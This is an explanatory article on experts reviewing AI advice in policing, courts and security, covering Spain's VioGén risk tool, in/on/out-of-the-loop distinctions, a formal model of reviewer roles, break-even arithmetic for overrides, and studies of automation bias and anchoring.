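# AI as Adviser, Expert as Decider: Human Validation of AI Decision Support in Security and Law

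## What it means for AI to advise and an expert to decide

In decision support, an AI system scores, ranks, drafts or recommends while a person keeps the authority to decide. Courts, law firms, police forces, immigration services and armed forces all use it. The system's advice may be a risk score, a possible face match, a draft brief or a proposed target. The expert who must check the advice before it takes effect is the reviewer, who accepts, changes or rejects it. A decision that departs from the advice is an override. Some of these systems learn from data and some only apply a fixed formula, but the division of labour is much the same.

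### One case from interview to decision

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used the VioGén system to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create it, told AlgorithmWatch that its formula is a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the answers that research has tied most closely to reoffending (*Automating Society Report 2020*).

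On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in their apartment outside Madrid. A New York Times investigation, which The Star ran as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), describes what followed. An officer at the police station clicked through 35 questions about the attack and the marriage, and the VioGén algorithm rated her "low risk". The police accepted the score and Hemid went home with no further protection. Her husband was released from custody the next day, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

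The assessment could have gone wrong at almost any step. The score depends on Hemid's answers, and she was tired and wanted the interview to end. Neighbours told the Times that no officer had interviewed them. The questionnaire may have left out a relevant risk factor, or the formula may have given it too little weight. The screen then reduced 35 answers to a two-word label. The officer could have raised the risk level but did not. A few days later Hemid won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Police have not released the assessment, so outsiders cannot tell which step went wrong.

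A judge can catch a mistake that the police missed, but only by looking beyond the risk score. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was the second official to consider her case but had relied on the same score as the first.

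The rules have since changed. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), now in force, requires officers to fill in the form themselves, try to check the answers against several sources and keep "don't know" answers to a minimum. The system then automatically assigns one of four risk levels. An officer who sees signs of danger that the form does not cover may raise the level but may not lower it, so a level that is too high stands until a later assessment. Protective measures for the assigned level start at once, and the system generates a report that goes to the judge and the prosecutor. Police repeat the assessment within 72 hours for a woman at extreme risk and within 60 or 90 days for one at low risk.

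Officials told the Times that officers accept the score about 95% of the time, and so seldom use this power. AlgorithmWatch traces the same figure to a 2014 study, so it may be old. It also doesn't show how carefully officers check the scores, since they could agree that often whether they checked every score or hardly any. Two deaths are also too few to judge the system as a whole. Government figures show repeat attacks falling from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, but Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, told the Times that the system's effectiveness remains unclear.

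### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. VioGén combines the first two, since nothing happens until an officer completes the form, but the resulting level then stands unless the officer raises it.

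People use "human in the loop" far more loosely than this. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes the phrase for conflating a feedback loop, in which information merely passes between person and machine, with a process of control or decision. Someone who labels data for a system is in a feedback loop but may have no say over any decision.

The phrase also covers two jobs. The expert may reach their own judgement, using the AI's output as one piece of evidence, or validate a judgement the AI has already made. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls the first "AI-in-the-loop" and keeps "human-in-the-loop" for systems that drive the decision while a person supervises or validates. It says the first should be evaluated by the quality of the person's decisions, and the second by the accuracy and reliability of the system.

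An officer who questions a victim and forms a view of the danger before looking at the score is judging with help, while one who sees "low risk" and asks whether anything is wrong with it is validating. The screen and the form can be identical in both cases, but only the first officer had a view before the score appeared, and that seems to matter. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which doctors made diagnoses after reading advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human, though humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, yet the quality of their diagnoses still rose and fell with the quality of the advice, whatever its label. Barot suggests that this may be because the doctors had no chance to form an opinion first, rather than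 because they were deferring to a machine.

A reviewer's job description does not show which of the two the reviewer is doing. In 2017 police in Durham, England, adopted the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy regulator. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make but that the system's recommendation has largely shaped. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

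The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to suggest the next step in immigration cases. The department told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that IPIC applies business rules and gives "recommendations only", and that staff accept or reject each one with no target for either. The campaign group Privacy International objects that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. If so, agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, even without a target.

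### Three setups

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer's part more exactly, using the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a procedure can and cannot calculate. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In the paper, the program represents the whole decision procedure and the human reviewer is the oracle.

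The definitions depend on the term "real query". A question to the human is a real query only if different answers can send the computation down different paths that can end in different outputs. The human may also stop the machine at any query, but it then produces nothing, and stopping does not count as an output.

In *trivial monitoring*, the machine makes no real queries. Its output for a given input is already fixed (mathematically, the machine computes a total function by itself), and the person decides only whether that output arrives. A weapon that selects and fires on targets while its supervisor can only break off the engagement fits this definition. Some administrative decisions also fit it, though less obviously. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency's credit scores, which lenders relied on when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank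 employee formally made each decision. But an employee who looks only at the score adds nothing that a program could not, and Chiodo and colleagues conclude that the apparent human decision at the end was trivial monitoring.

In *endpoint action*, the machine makes exactly one real query to a person, then halts, and the person's answer becomes the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. The security gates at the Melbourne Cricket Ground work this way: an AI scanner flags people who may be carrying weapons, and a guard searches them and decides. In April 2025, two men allegedly brought firearms through the gates. Early accounts blamed human error at the second check. Chiodo and colleagues think it likely that false alarms had reduced the guards' attention and their trust in the scanner, though this is conjecture.

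*Involved interaction* allows more than one real query, with no limit fixed beforehand, and corresponds to a Turing reduction. The person and the machine pass the work back and forth, and each answer changes what the machine does next. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of creative work with a large language model. A lawyer does the same when building a brief with one, striking out an argument, supplying a fact and asking for another draft.

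A long questionnaire is not enough to make an interaction involved. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are equivalent, as computation, to a single question with $2^{20}$ possible answers, or just over a million. VioGén's 35 questions therefore put it much closer to endpoint action than to a real exchange. Nobody could choose from a menu of a million options, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that people, unlike abstract oracles, get tired and give different answers to the same question. The scheme shows how much influence a procedure leaves open to a reviewer, but it cannot show how much of that influence a particular reviewer uses.

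### Who can fairly answer for the result

The setup matters for blame because it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they could not change. In a clear example from outside law and security, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, a role Chiodo and colleagues class as trivial monitoring. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for about four seconds, and first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly the time a person needs to react. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, so she was not blameless. But she alone faced criminal liability, although investigators had found Uber's safety culture poor. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning that the human absorbs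 the blame while the system stays in place.

With endpoint action it is easy to see who decided, since one person made one choice. But a reviewer who receives only a probability cannot tell what went into it, and so may not know enough to choose well. Involved interaction gives the reviewer more chances to notice and correct a fault. It also mixes the human and machine contributions, because each response affects the other's next one. Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off in which the more a reviewer can influence the result, the harder it becomes to explain afterwards who caused what.

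"Unavoidable" is a strong word for this loss of responsibility. The mathematics shows that more real queries create more possible paths, but the claim that responsibility then gets lost rests on an informal argument. Good records of what the reviewer saw and changed ought to recover some of it, though Chiodo and colleagues doubt that logs would be enough. Their practical advice does not depend on whether the loss is unavoidable. They want courts to be slow to hold a reviewer solely liable under any of the three setups, barring malice or serious negligence. They point to English asbestos cases as a possible model. The House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for when nobody could establish which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer.

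### Where the arrangement came from

Engineers met these problems in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits decades before courts did. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account. It observes that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over, and the situation is then likely to be abnormal and to call for more skill than usual. Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does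 not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The irony most relevant to decision support is that an organisation installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to confirm that it is deciding well. The person cannot repeat the calculation in the time available and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made their own decisions and checking the computer added to their work.

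Only some of this applies to a judge or an intelligence analyst. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a judge may have days and a case file that doesn't change. Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The points about fading skill and about checking a supposedly better decision-maker don't depend on speed, so they apply equally in a courtroom.

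Data protection law made the same arrangement a right of the person affected by the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, which gave organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Much of the vocabulary comes from weapons policy. In 2012 Human Rights Watch used "human-on-the-loop" for weapons that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them, and "human-out-of-the-loop" for those that act without human input. A US directive of the same year used different names. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, matched the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" to the on-the-loop kind. Human Rights Watch counted even a human-on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision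 was too limited to matter.

The arrangement has since reached ordinary users. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, ask their users for approval as they work, which makes the user both customer and overseer.

### Why institutions want a person there

Institutions usually give three reasons for having an expert decide. The first is that a person can catch errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) puts most weight on review while a system is running, because an operator can still step in before the output takes effect. Under the EU's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

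Legitimacy is another reason to have a person decide. Bainbridge remarked that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, however efficient they are. Barot argues for human decision-makers in justice in particular, where decisions must consider ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences as well as probabilities. French law prohibits judicial decisions based on automated processing.

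The remaining reason is accountability, because somebody has to be able to answer for the decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that consultancies recommend human oversight partly for this reason. The party held accountable may not be the reviewer. In 2020, for example, the family of Stefany González Escarraman won a verdict against the Spanish state for failing to assess her risk adequately and to protect her.

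## When a reviewer improves on the AI's advice

A reviewer who can catch the AI's errors can also add new ones by overriding correct advice. Review makes decisions more accurate only if it removes more errors than it adds. For a yes-or-no decision, three numbers are enough to work out whether it does.

### The break-even point

Let $a$ be the share of the AI's advice that is right, $c$ the share of wrong advice that the reviewer corrects, and $f$ the share of right advice that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final decision is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left its advice alone, or if the AI was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

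$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be $a$. The reviewer therefore adds $(1-a)c$ and takes away $af$, and comes out ahead only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its reviewer catches half of its errors but also overrides a tenth of its right answers. The reviewer corrects 50 decisions and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. At 90% accuracy, the break-even ratio of the share of errors caught to the share of right answers overridden is 9, and this reviewer's ratio is only 5. A reviewer who catches half the errors would have to override fewer than 5.6% of the right answers to improve accuracy.

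The break-even ratio rises steeply as the AI gets more accurate. At 98% accuracy, the ratio is 49, and the same reviewer would correct 10 decisions in 1,000 and spoil 98. At 70% accuracy, the ratio is 2.3, and the same reviewer would raise accuracy to 78%. So the same reviewer can help with a mediocre system and do harm with a good one.

Review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. An organisation that later learns the true answers can check this by counting the correct overrides. The number of overrides also limits how much review can raise accuracy. If Spanish police accept VioGén's score 95% of the time, review can raise the share of correct ratings by at most five percentage points, even if every override is right.

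A skilled reviewer can still make decisions less accurate than the AI's advice. In an example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a diagnostic AI is right in 90% of cases and human doctors in 80%. If the doctors override the AI whenever they disagree with it, the final decisions are the doctors' own, and accuracy drops to 80%. To improve on the AI, they have to accept its answer in most disagreements and override it only when they have a particular reason to think it is wrong, such as a fact it wasn't given.

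### Errors that differ in cost

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a court or a police force usually doesn't. If a wrong recommendation left in place does harm $w$, and a wrongful override does harm $r$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

Suppose a system like VioGén rates 1,000 women "low risk" and is right about 980 of them. An officer raises the level for 100 women, of whom 10 are in danger and 90 are not. Judged by accuracy alone, the officer has made the assessments worse, because accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. But if leaving a woman in danger without protection is 20 times as bad as protecting someone who doesn't need it, the total harm falls from 400 units to 290.

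*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, gives a related rule for the single case. A reviewer should override only when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to appear with wrong advice as with right advice, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{\text{value of accepting right advice} + \text{cost of a wrongful override}}{\text{value of catching an error} + \text{cost of missing one}}$$

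This is a stricter test than the break-even ratio. The ratio $c/f$ averages over all of a reviewer's overrides, so strong ones can make up for weak ones, but even the weakest override should meet the standard $\beta^*$.

Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another, because experiments can't settle that question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which allows some errors to count more than others. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or do so selectively enough that the person and AI together outperform either alone. The third also requires the reviewer to add few errors of their own.

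### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The value of $c$ depends on the reviewer's skill and on which errors the AI makes. If the AI and the reviewer rely on the same bad data, they will tend to be wrong together. The judge near Seville, for example, relied on the same "negligible" score as the police.

Suppose half of the AI's errors come from false answers on a form, and the reviewer sees only the form. A reviewer who catches half of the other errors then catches only a quarter of the total. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this reviewer can override no more than 2.8% of its right advice without lowering overall accuracy. That is half the limit for a reviewer who catches half of all errors. The reviewer might detect some false answers by talking to a neighbour, but not by reading the form more carefully.

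People and AI can also get the same cases wrong simply because those cases are hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting whether an offender would be rearrested. When the AI was wrong and one person working without its advice had disagreed with it, a second person, also working without the advice, rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. When the AI was right and the first person had disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. Independent second opinions were therefore much better at confirming the AI's correct answers than at catching its errors.

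### Sensitivity and readiness to override

A reviewer can have a poor ratio for two different reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates them with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the advice. Wrong advice usually looks more suspicious than right advice, but some right advice looks more suspicious than some wrong advice. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error, given the same apparent evidence of one.

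Both can be calculated from $c$ and $f$. Let $z$ be the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.1)=-1.28$. Then

$$d' = z(c) - z(f), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(c) + z(f)]$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity and $k$ is the threshold for overriding (textbooks usually call it $c$, which is already in use here). A high $k$ means a reluctant reviewer. The reviewer who catches half the errors and overrides a tenth of the right advice has a $d'$ of 1.28 and a $k$ of 0.64. The table compares this reviewer with three others, all working with an AI that is right 90% of the time.

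| Reviewer | Errors caught ($c$) | Right advice overridden ($f$) | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($k$) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to override | 78% | 30% | 1.28 | −0.12 | 70.8% |
| The reviewer above | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 86.0% |
| Reluctant to override | 22% | 2% | 1.28 | 1.41 | 90.4% |
| Better at spotting errors | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 93.5% |

The top three reviewers are equally good at telling wrong advice from right (their sensitivity) and differ only in how much evidence they want before overriding the AI (their threshold). The one who catches the fewest errors is the most accurate. Even with the ideal threshold, a reviewer with this sensitivity could reach only 90.6% accuracy. If the AI is right 98% of the time, this reviewer would do best by overriding almost nothing, and would gain only about one right decision in 20,000. Telling reviewers to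 be more sceptical or more trusting changes only their threshold. A large gain in accuracy needs higher sensitivity, which may require better evidence or more time. If missed errors are very harmful, though, a lower threshold may be right even though it reduces accuracy.

Langer and colleagues apply the same account to unfair advice. This requires first setting a standard of fairness, because reviewers with different standards will disagree about which outputs are errors.

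Sensitivity is hard to measure when the AI is rarely wrong. At 98% accuracy, a sample of 100 cases contains about two errors, and a reviewer who happens to catch both has a perfect score and, by the formula, infinite sensitivity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends pooling several tests and applying the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so that two out of two becomes 2.5 out of 3, or 83%.

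In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right in an average of 77 of every 100 cases. People's first answers conflicted with right advice in 21 cases, and they adopted the advice in only 34% of these, so they rejected about 14 right recommendations. Their first answers conflicted with wrong advice in 13 cases, and they kept their answers in 80% of these, which avoided about 10 of the AI's errors. That gives a $c$ of roughly 0.45 and an $f$ of roughly 0.18. The ratio $c/f$ is 2.5, below the 3.3 needed to match the AI alone. Accuracy works out at around 69% for people alone, 73% or 74% for people with advice, and 77% for the AI alone.

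These are averages, and in some datasets people with advice did beat the AI. But the averages don't fit the usual picture of a reviewer who defers too much. People abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong advice in fewer than three cases in 100. In another 10, they had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its answer. The largest loss came from people keeping their own wrong answers when the AI was right.

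Advice can also change how much evidence people require for a judgment without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026) found this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a study of 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those with only the exploration tools kept about the same standard as people working alone. In a forensic laboratory, a lower standard for declaring a match would mean more false accusations, and comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the change. Benk and Miller add that experts are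 just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people who differed in how well they knew the task, so the claim still needs to be tested on experts.

### What the experiments found

When a person and an AI together do better than either alone, the result is called complementarity, or synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on how often this happens. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' $g$), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

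The losses came from tasks in which people chose between set options, where the effect was −0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19. That gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting a risk score is a choice between set options, while drafting a brief with a language model is a creation task.

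Which of the two was better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. The AI alone scored 73% both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The break-even condition is consistent with these results, since a reviewer must meet a higher standard to improve on a stronger AI, and a weaker reviewer is less likely to meet it.

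Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

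That doesn't show that the losses have grown, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap, and leaving out unusual experiments reduces the newer loss to 0.20. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only a little of their work. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use. Still, better AI does not seem to have produced complementarity by itself. Results were better where the person and the AI did different parts of a task, which is not the same as one checking the other's finished answer. But this compares separate studies, so something else about those experiments could explain the better results.

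One objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, cites a survey of 124 studies, only six of which gave participants feedback on whether their decisions were right. Without that feedback, people cannot learn which kinds of advice to distrust. The results may therefore understate what reviewers could achieve with practice. However, some real reviewers also lack this feedback. An officer who raises a woman's risk level and gets her protection may never find out whether she needed it.

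How discouraging these results are depends on the alternative. Where the law forbids decisions by machine alone, as French law does for judicial decisions, the alternative is an unaided person, and people do better on average with the AI than without it. An institution that could let the system decide alone needs a better reason than accuracy to add a reviewer, unless it can show that this reviewer improves on the AI's advice.

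### Advice that arrives every day

Reviewers at work may see the same system's advice hundreds of times, and their response to it can change. They may come to accept all of it, tire of false alerts, or learn where the system is weak. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of such changes.

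They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that on the 200th day of a trial, officers who have never had the advice are right in 80% of cases, and officers who receive it for the first time that day are right in 86%. Officers who have had it all along are right in 82%, and those who had it until that day but then lost it are right in 76%.

- The immediate effect is what advice does for a newcomer, here a gain of 6 points.
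- The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and newcomers, here a loss of 4 points.
- The global effect compares always having the advice with never having it. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, here a gain of 2 points.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it. Here it is a loss of 4 points, which suggests that the officers' own skills have faded.

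A one-off experiment measures something close to the immediate effect, so it would lead this police force to expect 6 points when everyday use would yield 2. With other numbers, the experiment could underestimate the effect of everyday use, because people who do badly with a new tool may improve as they get used to it.

Running a longer trial doesn't solve the problem if it decides at random, case by case, whether to show the advice. Each reviewer then sees the advice on only some cases, so habits form more weakly than they would in full use. The cases without advice are not a clean comparison either, because the people deciding them have already been exposed to it. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error in three simplified models of behaviour. In one, reviewers follow the advice more and more as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimated effect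 differs from the true global effect by

$$-(1-p)(2a-1)\beta$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with advice and $\beta$ is how much full habituation raises the chance of following it. With advice on half the cases, an AI that is right 90% of the time and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 8 percentage points. It may seem odd that growing automation bias should count as a benefit. But if the AI is usually right, people who stop thinking and agree with it will be right more often too, so average accuracy can rise while the check itself disappears. In the model where false alerts wear reviewers down, the trial overstates the benefit instead.

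Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, which randomises reviewers rather than cases. Some reviewers always have the advice, some never do, and others start or stop receiving it on staggered dates. On any given day, researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it.

This design needs many reviewers. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more precisely than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 reviewers if habit was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. Few courts could supply that many. One field experiment on pretrial release followed a single judge. Its researchers found no sign that advice in one case affected later decisions, but they accept that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. The design also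 assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If a supplier updates a language model halfway through, the advice and the reviewer's habits change together. Wang and Baiocchi leave this problem to future work.

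## How AI advice changes an expert's judgement

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may judge a case differently from one who hasn't. They may look for less evidence, start from the AI's estimate instead of their own, or ignore good advice because the system recently made a bad mistake. Most research on these effects comes from aviation, medicine and online experiments with paid volunteers. Much less comes from courts, police stations or intelligence units, so applying it to those settings involves some guesswork.

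### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s for people's use of an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. This can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst accepts a false face match. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the analyst never opens the file of someone who raised no alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks for policymakers, notes that both kinds appeared in aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI systems.

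Commission errors are easiest to count when the same person judges a case with and without advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 professionals this way, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate displayed. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

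In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), someone who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. In another 29 estimates, the AI's advice turned a wrong answer into a right one. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the true percentage on average.

The 7% figure may be too high or too low. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, and people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes give one answer above 25% and one below it anyway, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice. But the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher than 7%.

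Neither this study nor the two that follow measured omission errors, which happen when the system stays silent. In all three, the AI gave an answer for the reviewer to accept or reject. Evidence on omissions still comes mainly from the older work.

### Who accepts wrong advice

Reviewers accept more wrong advice when rejecting it takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,784 paid online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure to check. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants marked each figure right or wrong, and a random half also had to type in the correct value for any figure they marked wrong.

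The *International AI Safety Report* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias, because the people who had to type, rather than just click, corrected fewer of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer of its right answers. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for overriding the AI without reducing their ability to tell its errors from its right answers.

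The experiment supports part of Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool. Making officials explain themselves only when they reject the tool's recommendation probably does discourage overrides, but it doesn't necessarily make decisions less accurate.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who liked it most missed more errors and were less accurate. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which rewarded suspicion, so it would be risky to conclude that sceptics make better reviewers. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, which does more harm when the AI is more accurate.

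Participants spotted 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants spent about as long on the AI's wrong figures (an average of 54 seconds) as on its right ones (55 seconds).

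In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries to look for an effect of military education. The members of the public had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They usually then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or switch. Whether the recommendation was right was random.

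In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and members of the public 9.0%. Only about half of this advice was wrong, and when it was, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and members of the public 18.2%.

Cadets also switched less often overall than the public. Kahn and colleagues report the rates as 14% against 23% in one place and 6.5% against 11.6% in another, but in both the public switched more than one and a half times as often. The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Neither group distinguished much between an AI and a human analyst.

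Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they accept they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and so had more reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys also took place three years apart, and the cadets were students, not serving officers.

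Knowing about AI may matter less than earlier work suggested. A 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those with more knowledge were better at judging when to trust it. The newer comparison took its public sample from that study. Once the analysis separated cadets from the public, knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

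### Anchoring on the AI's number

Anchoring is the pull that a first number exerts on a later estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number has this effect. It can lead a reviewer astray even if they reject the AI's figure. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist would say 20% alone, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight is 0.5. The pathologist has crossed the 25% threshold without accepting the AI's answer, and if the true figure is 20%, the advice has made a correct estimate wrong.

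In the pathology study, the average weight given to the AI's advice was 0.51, on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1. A regression gave a similar result, with a weight of 0.44 on the AI's figure and 0.55 on the pathologist's own first estimate. Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent of one's own view and about as good, though people usually move only about 30% of the way. The pathologists were less influenced by the AI's figures when those figures were poor, but they still did not discount them enough.

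The regression probably overstates how much the AI's advice changed people's estimates. Looking at an image a second time can make a person's estimate more accurate, and so bring it closer to that of any reasonably good AI, even if the person never sees the AI's estimate. Measuring how much of the change came from the AI would require a comparison group that repeated the task without advice.

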